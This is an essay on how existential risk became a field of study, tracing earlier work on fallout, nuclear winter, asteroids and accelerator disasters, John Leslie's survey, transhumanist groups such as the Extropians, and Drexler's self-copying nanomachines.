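# How existential risk became a field of study, and the part transhumanists played

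## What is the field of existential risk, and who were the transhumanists?

Existential Risk Studies is the academic field that examines how humanity might go extinct or suffer a catastrophe from which it could never recover. Its researchers treat asteroid impacts, nuclear war, engineered viruses, badly designed artificial intelligence and other dangers as a single subject. They ask how likely each one is and how people could lower the odds. The field is young. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford in 2005, and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk opened at Cambridge in 2012. In *Extinction of the human species*, ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) dates the growth of the scholarship to the last two decades.

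Fears about the end of the world are much older than that, but until the 1990s the people who studied one danger mostly had little to do with the people who studied another. Those who brought the study of these dangers together included many transhumanists, who hoped that technology would free people from ageing, from the limits of human intelligence and perhaps from biological bodies altogether. SJ Beard and Emile Torres (2024), two researchers in the field, argue in their history of it, *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, that those hopes gave the field its initial shape.

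### Kill mechanisms, and what more a field needs

A kill mechanism is a specific process that could wipe out humanity, such as an asteroid impact. About 66 million years ago, an asteroid some ten kilometres across struck the Yucatán peninsula, and the impact is still the leading explanation for the extinction of the dinosaurs. It threw dust into the stratosphere that blocked sunlight, so plants died and the animals that depended on them starved. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that researchers disagree about whether a similar impact would kill every human being. The odds of a large impact look small. Astronomers have traced the paths of 95% of the asteroids wider than one kilometre, and the philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of one that size hitting the Earth in the coming century at about 1 in 120,000.

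Nuclear winter works in much the same way. Smoke from burning cities, factories and oilfields rises into the upper atmosphere and dims the sun for years, causing harvests to fail across the world. But the science is less settled. Xia and colleagues estimated from models in 2022 that more than 5 billion people could die after a war between Russia and the United States, while Reisner and colleagues had predicted in 2019 that fires would send up less soot and do less damage. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly, though it would leave the survivors much less able to cope with anything else.

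In both examples, most deaths come from hunger in the dark, which the explosion causes indirectly. Geologists at the University of Maryland therefore distinguish the trigger of a mass extinction from the killing agent it produces, and both from the killing mechanism, which is a change in the victims' bodies. Writers on human extinction use the term more loosely. Beard and Torres apply "kill mechanisms", without defining it, to anything that could annihilate humanity, and this looser sense is more useful for a history of their field. They add that before the second half of the twentieth century, scientists agreed on no such mechanism except the second law of thermodynamics, which implies that the whole universe will eventually run down.

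To form a field, specialists in different threats to humanity need a shared name for their subject, a shared definition of it, and methods that apply to more than one threat. They also need to cite one another and, eventually, to have institutions that employ them. A book that covers asteroids, plagues and bombs in successive chapters does not create a field by itself, because the asteroid specialists will go on reading astronomy and the plague specialists will go on reading epidemiology.

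Beard and Torres don't offer quite this kind of test. The closest they come is listing four ways in which schools of thought within the field differ: how researchers define their key terms, what values motivate them, how they classify risks and what methods they use. It is surprising to see values on this list, since we wouldn't expect to need them in a description of volcanology, for example. But an asteroid and a virus have almost nothing in common as physical processes. They are linked by what they threaten, and studying them together seems natural only to people who care about it in a particular way.

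### Bostrom's definition

Most of the field still starts from the definition in Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002). He defined an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would either wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

The second half of that sentence covers much more than extinction. A cataclysm might destroy industrial civilisation but leave scattered groups of people alive. The easily reached coal, oil and minerals that their ancestors used to industrialise would be gone, so their descendants might farm for thousands of years without ever regaining present-day technology. Bostrom counts this as an existential disaster even though humanity survives, but he thought outcomes of this sort much less probable than sudden extinction.

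His definition also excludes catastrophes from which humanity could eventually recover, such as a world war fought with conventional weapons or a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years. He explicitly excluded a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan. Xia and colleagues have since estimated that such a war could kill more than 2 billion people, but it would still not qualify unless those deaths led to an irreversible collapse.

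Everything therefore depends on what Bostrom meant by "potential". He called the case of the stranded survivors a "crunch", which he defined as the permanent thwarting of humankind's potential to develop into "posthumanity", a word that comes from the transhumanists.

### The transhumanists

Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome the biological limits of human life, including ageing and limited intelligence. In *What Is Transhumanism?*, Bostrom (1998) described it as rejecting the nearly universal assumption that the human condition is fundamentally constant. Transhumanists think people can change human nature, as well as redistribute wealth and refine their tools.

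Such changes might produce a posthuman, a being or society of beings with capacities far beyond those of present humans. In a note to his 2002 paper, Bostrom described "technologically highly enhanced beings", with much greater intellectual and physical powers and much longer lives, whom "we might one day be able to become". The word is also used differently in the humanities. In the encyclopedia entry *Transhumanism*, the anthropologist Farman (2022) describes a range of "posthumanist" thinkers who deny that human beings are masters of nature or exceptions to it. Their claim is about what people already are, and it does not commit them to longer lives or better brains.

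The biologist Julian Huxley coined the term "transhumanism" in a 1957 essay. Farman points out that Huxley wrote nothing about machines in it and looked forward to techniques of spiritual development. Later figures connected the idea to technology. Robert Ettinger, an American physics teacher, proposed freezing the dead until medicine could revive them, a practice known as cryonics, and adopted the word "transhuman" in a 1972 book. The futurist Fereidoun Esfandiary, who renamed himself FM-2030, taught in New York and Los Angeles and gathered a following. But through the 1970s and 1980s, the enthusiasts for cryonics, for life extension and for space colonies often kept to separate clubs.

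Transhumanists came together in California at the end of the 1980s. Bostrom's *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005) is the fullest short account, and was written by an insider. Max More, who had moved to California from Britain, published the first issue of *Extropy* magazine with Tom Morrow in 1988, and the two founded the Extropy Institute in 1992. ("Extropy" was meant as the opposite of entropy, a measure of disorder in physics.) Their followers, the Extropians, were mainly American and mainly libertarian. One of More's original principles was "spontaneous order", which he later replaced with the less partisan "open society". The institute held conferences, but Bostrom thought its email list perhaps mattered more. Many people first met transhumanist ideas there in the mid-1990s, though Bostrom admitted that the quality of the postings varied enormously. Some of the regulars, including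 the economist Robin Hanson and the Swedish student Anders Sandberg, later wrote about the risks of new technology.

Europe also had transhumanist groups. In *Re: History of Transhumanism and Extropy*, a message posted on 30 October 1997, Bostrom (1997) counted one in Sweden and another forming in the Netherlands, and mentioned that he would meet David Pearce that Sunday to plan a third, for Britain. Pearce was a utilitarian who wanted to abolish suffering by technical means. Early in 1998 the two men founded the World Transhumanist Association. They wanted it to include people of every political persuasion and to make transhumanism respectable in universities, where some critics thought the earlier gatherings cultish. The association existed alongside the Extropy Institute. Farman writes that it grew out of the institute's dissolution, but that cannot be right, because Bostrom's history,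 written seven years after the association was founded, names the institute's current president.

The association's founding Declaration, in the version that Bostrom reprinted and dated to 2002, names two possible tragedies: that people might lose the benefits of new technology through needless prohibitions, and that intelligent life might go extinct in a disaster or war involving advanced technology. The association also published a scholarly journal, first called the *Journal of Transhumanism* and later the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*. Bostrom's 2002 paper, which gave the field its standard definition of existential risk, appeared in that journal.

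### The thesis of Beard and Torres

Beard and Torres go much further. They divide the history of the field into three "waves", or research paradigms roughly in the sense used by Thomas Kuhn, the philosopher and historian of science. Each is a set of concepts and practices that researchers share. The first wave combined transhumanism with total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of wellbeing, including the wellbeing of people who would not otherwise exist. Its members mostly sorted risks by cause and looked for ways to interrupt each one. The second wave developed after 2009 alongside effective altruism, a movement of people who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. It brought far more funding, a habit of calculating expected value, and longtermism, the view that the far future should take priority because most people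 who will ever live may live then. Its members did not have to be transhumanists. Scholars from disaster studies, environmental science and public policy shaped the third wave. They study what makes whole societies vulnerable, and they share no single ethical theory. Beard and Torres stress that the waves overlap and that many researchers have moved between them.

Beard and Torres's claim about the field's origins concerns its first wave. If the future could contain vast numbers of people with lives far better than any lived today, anything that might prevent that future matters a great deal. The technologies that transhumanists placed their hopes in were often the ones that could prevent it. Gene editing that might reverse ageing might also help somebody build a pathogen worse than any in nature. In Beard and Torres's account, people who were considering the benefits of emerging technologies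 in the late 1990s gradually began to consider the harms too, and saw the need for a unified study of how to develop such technologies safely.

Beard and Torres date the start of the unified field to Bostrom's 2002 paper, not to the 1990s. They class the earlier work of novelists and worried scientists as prehistory, but grant that the philosopher John Leslie and the astronomer Martin Rees did much to lay the foundations. They offer little direct evidence about the late 1990s, since the two warnings they quote at this point in the argument come from 2000 and 2002. Earlier, in 1986, the engineer Eric Drexler wrote the first book on molecular nanotechnology, the proposed building of objects atom by atom with molecular machines. He was already worried enough about its safety to found an institute that same year.

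If a field needs institutions, even 2002 seems too early a starting date. Bostrom's paper that year supplied a definition, a classification and a programme of research, but the Oxford institute came three years later. In the paper, Bostrom complained that scholars had written more about the life habits of the dung fly than about existential risks. Beard and Torres are not neutral about this history. They want the field to draw on more disciplines and more ethical views, and they think the first wave's transhumanism held it back because so few people share it.

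### A short chronology

Most of the dates below come from Bostrom's history and the references in his 2002 paper. The Singularity Institute, which studied artificial intelligence, existed by 2001, when Bostrom cited a text on its website. Beard and Torres are therefore wrong to say that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2005, though that date is common.

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1986 | Eric Drexler publishes *Engines of Creation*, on molecular nanotechnology, and founds the Foresight Institute with Christine Peterson |
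| 1988 | Max More and Tom Morrow bring out the first issue of *Extropy* |
| 1992 | More and Morrow found the Extropy Institute |
| 1993 | The writer Vernor Vinge predicts superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and soon afterwards the end of the human era: the "Singularity" |
| 1996 | John Leslie publishes *The End of the World*, on the science and ethics of human extinction |
| 1998 | Bostrom and David Pearce found the World Transhumanist Association; Robin Hanson circulates a version of "The Great Filter", on why the sky shows no sign of other civilisations |
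| 2000 | The computer scientist Bill Joy, in *Wired*, calls on researchers to give up the most dangerous technologies |
| 2001 | Bostrom presents an early version of "Existential Risks" at a Foresight Institute gathering in Palo Alto in April; Yudkowsky publishes a text on "friendly" artificial intelligence |
| 2002 | "Existential Risks" appears in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology* |
| 2003 | Martin Rees publishes *Our Final Century* |
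| 2005 | Bostrom establishes the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford |

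## How was human extinction studied before the late 1990s?

Some of the physicists who built the first atomic bomb worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. In *A Brief History of Existential Risk*, Beard and Bronson (2023) say they think this was the first scientific concern that nuclear weapons might end humanity, and that the physicists quickly dismissed it. Over the next fifty years, scientists described several more ways humanity might die out, some of them much harder to dismiss. But the people who studied fallout, asteroids and pollution belonged to different disciplines, gathered different evidence and asked governments for different things.

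### Radioactive fallout

In March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, and radioactive dust fell on the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. That December the philosopher Bertrand Russell gave a BBC talk called "Man's Peril", which McMaster University's *Remember your humanity, and forget the rest* describes as his most celebrated broadcast. He then sought an authoritative statement from scientists, and Albert Einstein signed it shortly before he died.

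In *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto*, Russell and Einstein (1955) explained that a hydrogen bomb that explodes near the ground or under water throws radioactive particles into the upper air. These sink gradually and fall as dust or rain, perhaps very far from the target. They warned that a war with many such bombs "might quite possibly put an end to the human race", with a minority dying suddenly and the majority slowly, of disease. (Beard and Torres omit "quite" when they quote this, which weakens the warning.) Russell and Einstein thought the loss of London, New York and Moscow would be a minor disaster by comparison, since the world might recover from it in a few centuries. They also admitted that nobody knew how widely the particles would spread, and that no expert called the worst outcome certain.

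Russell and Einstein proposed abolishing war. They supported a ban on hydrogen bombs as a first step, but expected both sides to start making them again as soon as fighting broke out. Nine of the manifesto's eleven signatories had won Nobel prizes, and it led to a conference of scientists in 1957 at Pugwash, a village in Nova Scotia. The Pugwash Conferences that followed kept scientists from both sides of the Cold War talking. Beard and Bronson credit them with background work for the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. Their work therefore extended beyond nuclear weapons, but it was still about weapons, and private talks between Soviet and American scientists were of little use to astronomers worried about comets.

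The best-known symbol of danger from this period is the Doomsday Clock, which shows how near the world is to destruction. Scientists from the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1945 and put the clock on its cover two years later. For decades the *Bulletin* set the clock mainly by the nuclear arms race, although it could in principle have combined every danger in one figure. After the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949, for example, the *Bulletin* moved the hands from seven minutes to midnight to three.

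### Nuclear winter

By the early 1980s some scientists had come to fear the smoke from a nuclear war more than the radioactivity. In *Nuclear Winter* (1983), the astronomer and broadcaster Carl Sagan explained to readers of *Parade* magazine how his group had reached this view. They first calculated how much the Earth should cool after a major volcanic eruption, and their answers, usually a fraction of a degree, agreed well with measurements. They then worked with Richard Turco, who had studied the effects of nuclear weapons for many years, and applied their models to nuclear war. Paul Crutzen and John Birks had already pointed out in 1982 that burning cities and forests would produce an enormous quantity of smoke.

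In *Nuclear winter*, published in *Science*, Turco, Toon and colleagues (1983) simulated wars of several thousand megatons. In many of these simulations, dust and smoke encircled the Earth within one or two weeks, average daylight fell to a few per cent of normal, and land temperatures dropped to between −15 and −25 °C. They called the results necessarily imprecise, but warned that many species, including humans, might not survive.

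The 1983 nuclear winter models were rough. In *Climate and Smoke*, a 1990 reappraisal, Turco, Toon and colleagues described the 1983 figures as first-order estimates. The original calculations assumed average annual sunlight and treated land and ocean separately, so the sea could not warm the continents. Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider used a model in which it could, found milder cooling, and argued in 1986 that the most apocalyptic conclusions had become extremely improbable. This weakened the case that nuclear winter would cause extinction, although a much smaller drop in temperature than first predicted can still ruin a harvest.

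Sagan had not waited for this debate. He wrote for *Parade* before the scientific paper appeared, deliberately, according to Beard and Torres, and organised a conference and a book with the biologist Paul Ehrlich. His remedy differed from Russell's because the mechanism was different. If the climate would collapse only after a war of a certain size, governments could prevent the collapse without abolishing war. Sagan (1983) therefore proposed in *Foreign Affairs* that they cut the world's strategic arsenals to a small percentage of their existing size. The campaign seems to have had some influence. Beard and Torres report that in 1988 the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev told Ronald Reagan how much Sagan had mattered to ending proliferation.

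### Asteroid impacts

Luis Alvarez, a physicist, and his son Walter, a geologist, proposed in 1980 that an asteroid had killed the dinosaurs. They had found unusually large amounts of iridium in a thin layer of clay from the time of the extinction. Iridium is scarce in the Earth's crust but much more common in asteroids.

This claim challenged a view that, according to Beard and Torres, had been dominant since at least the 1850s: global catastrophes do not happen, and apparent mass extinctions are products of an incomplete fossil record. The debate lasted until 1990, when researchers identified the buried crater at Chicxulub, in Yucatán, as the site of the impact. Many scientists then accepted that a global catastrophe had happened and therefore could happen again.

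The Alvarez hypothesis also helped to prompt research on nuclear winter, as both involve particles that block sunlight. But the specialists shared ideas about atmospheric physics, and a climate modeller could use a geologist's work on dust without either of them asking whether asteroids or nuclear weapons deserved more attention.

In 1992 a NASA working group proposed the Spaceguard Survey, a network of telescopes to search for asteroids and comets that could hit Earth. Two years later, pieces of the comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 struck the far side of Jupiter, and astronomers on Earth photographed the scars once the planet's rotation brought them into view. In 1998 NASA set a goal of finding 90% of the near-Earth asteroids wider than one kilometre within ten years. Impacts are much easier to predict than wars because astronomers can count the objects and calculate their orbits decades ahead. With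 enough warning, they might also be able to push one aside.

### Environmental collapse

Warnings about the environment often had mixed motives. Beard and Torres write that two early books on the collapse of civilisation, by William Vogt and Fairfield Osborn, were full of racial prejudice and of concern for the survival of "the West" in particular. Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* (1962) was far more rigorous. Carson, a marine biologist, described how pesticides such as DDT accumulate in the tissues of plants and animals, and thought some of these chemicals might damage the hereditary material in their cells. Unusually for a specialist, she also named contamination, along with extinction by nuclear war, as the central problem of her age.

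*The Limits to Growth* (1972) went further in examining how global problems affect one another. The Club of Rome, an association of scientists, economists, diplomats and officials, commissioned it from a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The team built a computer model that linked world population, industry, food production, pollution and resource depletion. In the model, feeding more people requires more industry, which creates more pollution, which lowers harvests. As the best resources run out, industry must spend more of its capital on extracting the rest, leaving less for everything else. The team concluded that if the trends of the time continued unchanged, growth would reach its limits within a hundred years.

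*The Limits to Growth* (1972) described a sudden fall in population and industrial capacity as the likely result of continued growth. Some people would survive this collapse, and the report recommended avoiding it by deliberately halting growth. Many economists objected that the model gave too little weight to prices and invention, since people tend to look for substitutes when something becomes expensive. The debate was about economics and resources, and people concerned about asteroids took no part in it.

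### Accelerator disasters

Physicists have also imagined ways one of their own machines might destroy the Earth. The philosopher John Leslie described two of them for a general academic audience. In one, which he explained in *The end is nigh* (Leslie, 1996), a particle accelerator might produce a small lump of quark matter, an extremely dense form of matter. The lump would change everything it touched into more quark matter until it had consumed the planet.

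The other involves a field that physicists think fills all of space. The field may be like a ball trapped in a hollow on a hillside, able to fall lower if something knocks it loose. Leslie warned that a violent enough collision might do this, making the field settle at a lower level in one minute region. That region would then keep growing at almost the speed of light, engulfing the Earth and the rest of the galaxy.

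The standard reassurance is that collisions like these already happen in nature. Cosmic rays are particles from space, and some carry far more energy than any particle in an accelerator. If such collisions could destroy planets, they presumably would have done so already. Leslie wasn't entirely convinced in the case of quark matter. He pointed out that cosmic rays would make only minuscule lumps high in the atmosphere, which might decay before they met enough ordinary matter to grow.

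In 1999, as the Brookhaven laboratory in New York prepared to start a new collider, alarming reports appeared in the press and the laboratory's director asked four physicists to review the danger. They noted that the Moon, which has no atmosphere to shield it, has survived billions of years of direct strikes by cosmic rays. Three other physicists published a review the same year that relied on collisions between cosmic rays in open space. Any dangerous lumps of matter from those collisions would eventually have fallen into stars and destroyed them. Both groups concluded that the collider was safe.

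These reviews addressed the danger more directly than anyone had addressed nuclear winter, and their physics looks strong. But the physicist Adrian Kent later objected that the reviewers had not properly considered how low the risk of killing everyone would need to be to be acceptable. Particle physics can't answer that question, because it depends on how bad extinction would be and on what risks people already accept from other causes. No laboratory employed anyone to work on those subjects.

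### The etiological approach

Beard and Torres call these scientists' usual method the "etiological approach", from the medical term for the study of causes. A researcher begins with one primary cause and traces the steps from it to catastrophe, as Sagan's group did for nuclear war. The researcher then looks for a point where someone could interrupt the sequence. Beard and Torres accept that this gives scholars a well-defined research programme, but they think it works only if a danger has few causal pathways and researchers can model them fairly simply.

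It also gives specialists little reason to compare dangers. Someone studying how much soot a burning city produces does not need to know how often asteroids hit the Earth. Remedies such as cutting the number of warheads or building better telescopes to find asteroids also address only one danger each.

Comparing dangers is useful when one measure might protect people against several of them. Large stores of food would help after a nuclear war, an asteroid impact or a very large volcanic eruption, because all of these would kill mainly by ruining harvests. The stores might seem too expensive to a specialist in one of these dangers but worthwhile to somebody who added up the benefits across all of them. Beard and Torres observe that concerned scientists have often opposed similar measures, including famine relief and civil defence. Some doubted that the measures would work. They may also have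 feared that people who felt protected would do less to prevent the disaster.

Beard and Torres's phrase "simple causal chains" fits fallout and asteroids better than it fits the Club of Rome's model in *The Limits to Growth*, which has no single trigger. The model was built to show how several trends act on one another, and Beard and Torres themselves call it the first of its kind. Their phrase therefore can't fully describe the work of the scientists they list. But the model left out war and laboratories that could cause disease, and nobody extended it into a general study of how humanity might end.

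### Asimov, Schell and Parfit

A few writers looked at the dangers more broadly. Isaac Asimov, a professor of biochemistry better known for his science fiction, published *A Choice of Catastrophes* in 1979. Beard and Bronson consider it the first non-fiction book to classify and explore the entire range of possible existential catastrophes. Asimov sorted them into five classes by how much they would destroy: the universe, the Sun, the Earth, human life, or only civilisation. Because he sorted by damage rather than cause, a plague and an invasion from space could fall into the same class. The book was popular science and gave researchers no technical problem to work on. Its classes also didn't help anyone decide what to work on first, because the largest catastrophes, such as the death of the Sun, are also the most distant.

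Jonathan Schell wrote only about nuclear war, but he thought harder about what makes extinction different from other disasters. In *The Fate of the Earth*, which *The New Yorker* printed in 1982, he distinguished the deaths of people now alive from a "second death", the loss of all the generations who would never be born. He knew that scientists couldn't prove a nuclear war would kill everyone, but he argued that nobody has the right to gamble with the whole human future, so people should act as though extinction were certain to follow. That works as an argument for disarmament, but anyone who applied it to every possible cause of extinction would have to give them all absolute priority and would have no way to choose among them.

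Beard and Torres report that Sagan calculated that some 500 trillion people might yet live if humanity survived on Earth for another ten million years. On those numbers, extinction would destroy a million times as many lives as a war that killed 500 million people.

The British philosopher Derek Parfit gave the best-known version of this thought. Near the end of *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity and a nuclear war that kills 100%. He expected most people to see a greater difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars, but he believed the opposite. In 1984 the last 1% was fewer than 50 million people, but they could have rebuilt. Civilisation is only a few thousand years old, and the Earth may remain habitable for another billion years, so killing the survivors might prevent almost all of human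 history.

*On the Wrongness of Human Extinction* (Beard and Kaczmarek, 2020) describes this appeal to future lives as the most common argument for making extinction a global priority, and connects it with the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who called the end of humanity "the greatest of conceivable crimes". Narveson (1983), by contrast, regarded the survival of the species as an interest that living people share, and saw no duty to create new people merely to prolong it. The disagreement matters because Parfit's conclusion depends on treating the absence of future people as a loss.

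Although Parfit wrote about nuclear war, his reasoning applies equally well to a virus or an asteroid. Anyone who accepts it has a reason to care about every cause of extinction, and in that respect it comes closer to the foundation of a field than Asimov's long list does. But Parfit did not list possible causes or estimate their probabilities, and the comparison takes up only about two pages of a very long book on ethics and personal identity. He thanked John Leslie, among others, for commenting on drafts of the whole book.

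### John Leslie's *The End of the World*

Leslie, who taught philosophy at the University of Guelph in Canada, put a list of the dangers, their probabilities and the ethics into one book, *The End of the World* (1996). His publisher described it as the first comprehensive survey, though Asimov had published one earlier. Leslie's was a different kind of work, with two chapters on the dangers, a chapter on judging the risks, and another on why anyone should want to prolong human history.

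Ronald Bracewell, an electrical engineer at Stanford, reproduced the catalogue in *Apocalypse sooner or later*, his 1996 review of the book for Times Higher Education:

| Group | Threats |
|---|---|
| Already well recognised | Nuclear war; biological war; chemical war; loss of the ozone layer; the greenhouse effect; poisoning by pollution; disease |
| Often unrecognised: natural | Volcanic eruptions; asteroids and comets; an ice age caused by an interstellar cloud; a nearby supernova; other huge explosions in space; the unpredictable breakdown of a complex system; something unknown |
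| Often unrecognised: man-made | Unwillingness to rear children; genetic engineering; nanotechnology; computers; the failure of some other technology that people had come to depend on; a new big bang in a laboratory; an all-destroying change in the state of space; extraterrestrials; something unknown |
| From philosophy | Threats associated with religions; Schopenhauer's pessimism; negative utilitarianism; the prisoner's dilemma |

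The man-made disasters include extraterrestrials, for reasons that are not obvious. The last group contains ideas that might lead people to choose extinction or cause it unintentionally. Negative utilitarians care above all about reducing suffering, and a painless end to humanity would end human suffering. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off, as two countries may in an arms race.

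Most of the catalogue is organised by cause, and Beard and Torres count Leslie among those who used the etiological approach. He often described the causes in detail. In his newspaper article, he described a country that vaccinates its own people and then attacks its enemies with an engineered disease, only for the vaccine to fail. He worried that loss of the ozone layer would harm the plankton on which ocean life depends, and remarked that nobody can cover the world's plants and animals with sunburn cream. He also described a feedback in which warming releases methane from land and seabed, which causes more warming.

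Leslie also mentioned much more speculative dangers, such as a "green scum disaster", in which a modified organism chokes out all other life, and a "grey goo calamity", caused by tiny machines that copy themselves. He thought the second was probably two or three centuries away, but that computers could become dangerous sooner. They already helped to control nuclear weapons, and some artificial intelligence researchers expected machines to overtake humans within a century. A few of them thought it might then be good for machines to replace people. Leslie disagreed because he doubted that computers would ever be conscious, however clever they became, and he thought that without consciousness they couldn't have lives worth living.

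Leslie first put the chance of human extinction within the next five centuries at about 5%, a figure he called a "guesstimate". He then raised it to 40% because of the doomsday argument, rather than any new discovery about bombs or viruses. The argument draws a conclusion about humanity's prospects from our position in the order of human births. In the book, he gives a slightly lower figure than in the article, perhaps 30%.

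Bracewell thought Leslie should have calculated the total risk. Leslie had declined to combine his separate probabilities, on the grounds that the total could not exceed 100%. That is a good reason not to add them, but if the dangers are independent, the correct method is to multiply the chances of surviving each one. If each of the 23 dangers in the first three groups had a 5% chance of killing everyone, adding them would give an impossible risk of 115%. Multiplying the chances of survival gives a 31% chance of surviving all 23 (0.95^23), which leaves a risk of 69%.

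Bracewell was right that a method existed, but it would have helped Leslie less than Bracewell implied, because the dangers are not independent. Leslie suggested that warming, ozone loss, poisoning and habitat destruction might together cause an environmental collapse that none of them would cause alone. And two of the 23 entries are "something-we-know-not-what", whose probabilities nobody can estimate from evidence. Leslie's 5% is best read as an informed person's impression after considering the list at length. It was still an attempt to estimate the total danger to humanity, which the specialists had no reason to make.

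Leslie's ethics resembled Parfit's reasoning but went further. Palazzi (2014), in *Would Human Extinction Be Morally Wrong?*, notes that Leslie declared himself a total utilitarian, so he counted the happiness of people who might never exist. He also had defended a form of Neo-Platonism since the 1970s, which holds that the universe may exist because it is ethically required to. Someone with that view is unlikely to be morally indifferent to whether the universe contains happy people.

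Leslie's opponents were philosophers who saw ethics as a way to reduce conflict among whatever people exist. On their view, somebody who is never born has lost nothing and has no right to be born. Leslie considered this doctrine so dangerous that he listed it among the threats to human survival, "assuming that anyone listened to philosophers". He was only partly joking, and he listed it again in *Risking human extinction* (Leslie, 1999), alongside biological warfare and runaway warming.

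Critics who shared Leslie's concern about extinction still found gaps in his argument. In *Doom soon?*, Tännsjö (1997) sympathised with the main thrust of the book but rejected the doomsday argument, and complained that Leslie had neglected the "repugnant conclusion". This is Parfit's name for an implication of total utilitarianism, that a large enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living would be better than a smaller population of very happy people. Palazzi adds that Leslie's two foundations, Platonism and utilitarianism, fit together badly, because Platonists value virtue for its own sake while utilitarians value actions for their results.

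These are serious objections to total utilitarianism, but they weaken the case against extinction less. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, describes other philosophers who think that humanity, like other valuable things that already exist, is worth conserving for its own sake. Leslie's argument also made no use of transhumanism. It depends on a very long future full of happy people, who need not be smarter or longer-lived than we are.

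Leslie therefore had most of what a field needed: a broad catalogue of dangers, an overall estimate of the risk and a moral reason to treat the dangers together. He lacked a technical name for his subject (he wrote of "Doom Soon"), and because he set out to explain extinction, his scheme had no clear place for a permanent collapse with survivors. He also had no research institute or group of colleagues working on the same list. Bracewell's review reproduced the entire catalogue but ended by telling readers to concentrate on population growth.

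## Why did transhumanists come to fear the technologies they hoped for?

Leslie had no special hopes for self-copying machines or clever computers when he put them on his list of dangers in 1996. Some transhumanists were already worried about the same machines, but they had become interested in molecular nanotechnology and artificial intelligence because they expected them to end poverty, disease and ageing. Anyone who works out how powerful a machine would have to be to do that will eventually ask what harm it could do.

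Beard and Torres think this reasoning produced the unified study of existential risk. It has five steps:

1. A posthuman future could be immensely good.
2. Reaching it would require powerful technologies, such as molecular nanotechnology and superintelligence (an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human minds in practically every field).
3. Those same technologies could destroy everyone.
4. Never developing them would also forfeit the posthuman future.
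5. So the task is to learn how to develop them safely.

This five-step argument is a reconstruction. The writers who contributed to it in the 1980s and 1990s seldom gave every step, and some rejected one or two.

### What each step assumes

Step 1 is a value judgement, and many people reject it. Bell and Taillandier, in *Cosmos-Politanism* (2024), mention several critics, including the political scientist Francis Fukuyama, who called transhumanism the world's most dangerous idea, and the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought genetic engineering would endanger equality and autonomy. Someone who agrees with them could replace step 1 with a more modest hope, such as a world without cancer or dementia. Step 2 would then be harder to defend, because ordinary medicine might achieve as much without superintelligence.

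Steps 2 and 3 are claims about what technology can do. People can accept them without holding transhumanist values, but they must believe that the technologies would work. In 2001 the chemist Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate, argued that no machine could pick up atoms and place them one by one as the nanotechnologists imagined. If he was right, people will get neither the cures nor the grey goo. Enthusiasts may have done so much of the early worrying because most other people had not taken the machines seriously enough to fear them.

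Step 4 depends on step 1, since people who see nothing good in a posthuman future lose nothing by giving it up. Even for people who do value it, the first four steps aren't enough to support the conclusion in step 5. Suppose that a posthuman future is worth V, a good future without the dangerous technologies is worth H, and extinction is worth 0. If developing the technologies has a probability p of killing everyone, the expected value of going ahead is (1 − p)V, which is higher than H when p is less than 1 − H/V. By this calculation, someone who thinks the posthuman future is only 10% better than the alternative should accept an extinction risk of up to about 9%, and someone who thinks it is a hundred times better should accept a risk of up to 99%.

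So hope alone could justify recklessness. The argument leads to caution only if people can lower p by studying the danger first, a large assumption that the five steps leave out. If some years of research would cut the risk from 20% to 10%, that research is worth a tenth of V, minus whatever is lost through the delay. The more someone hopes for from the posthuman future, the more the research is worth to them. The calculation also treats extinction as a loss to weigh against gains. Jonathan Schell opposed any gamble with the human future and would have refused to weigh extinction this way.

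People can also reach step 5 without transhumanist hopes. If somebody will build these technologies whatever anyone else wants, it makes sense to learn how to survive them. Two of the earliest writers on the subject relied on this reasoning at least as much as on their hopes.

### Self-copying machines

One of them was Drexler. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), he proposed molecular machines called assemblers, which would bond atoms together in almost any stable arrangement. He expected them to make goods very cheaply, build spacecraft, and repair the body's cells from inside, so that doctors could cure diseases, reverse ageing, and perhaps even revive people frozen by cryonics organisations. Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, wrote in the foreword that the new possibilities could lead towards "wealth or poverty, health or sickness, peace or war".

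An assembler is too small to build anything large on its own, so Drexler proposed that assemblers build more assemblers. He imagined one that copies itself in a thousand seconds. If each copy does the same, the number doubles every thousand seconds and exceeds 68 billion after ten hours, or 36 doublings. In less than two days they would outweigh the Earth, though Drexler noted that they would run out of chemicals long before that.

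Machines that copy themselves could make goods cheap, but the same doubling could make an accident fatal. In a chapter called "Engines of Destruction", Drexler described replicators that could feed on living things, spread like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust in days. People in his circle already called this the "gray goo problem". He also worried about deliberate misuse. A state with assemblers could build new weapons quickly and in enormous numbers. It might even decide to do without its citizens, because machines could do the work and fighting for which governments have always needed people.

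*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a 2004 survey by Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, lists writers who voiced fear of runaway machines in every decade since the 1910s, but it credits Drexler with the first discussion of safeguards for molecular-scale replicators. He suggested that researchers begin in tiny sealed laboratories that would destroy their contents if anyone broke them open. For the longer term he proposed "active shields", machines spread throughout the environment that would find and destroy dangerous replicators, much as white blood cells attack bacteria.

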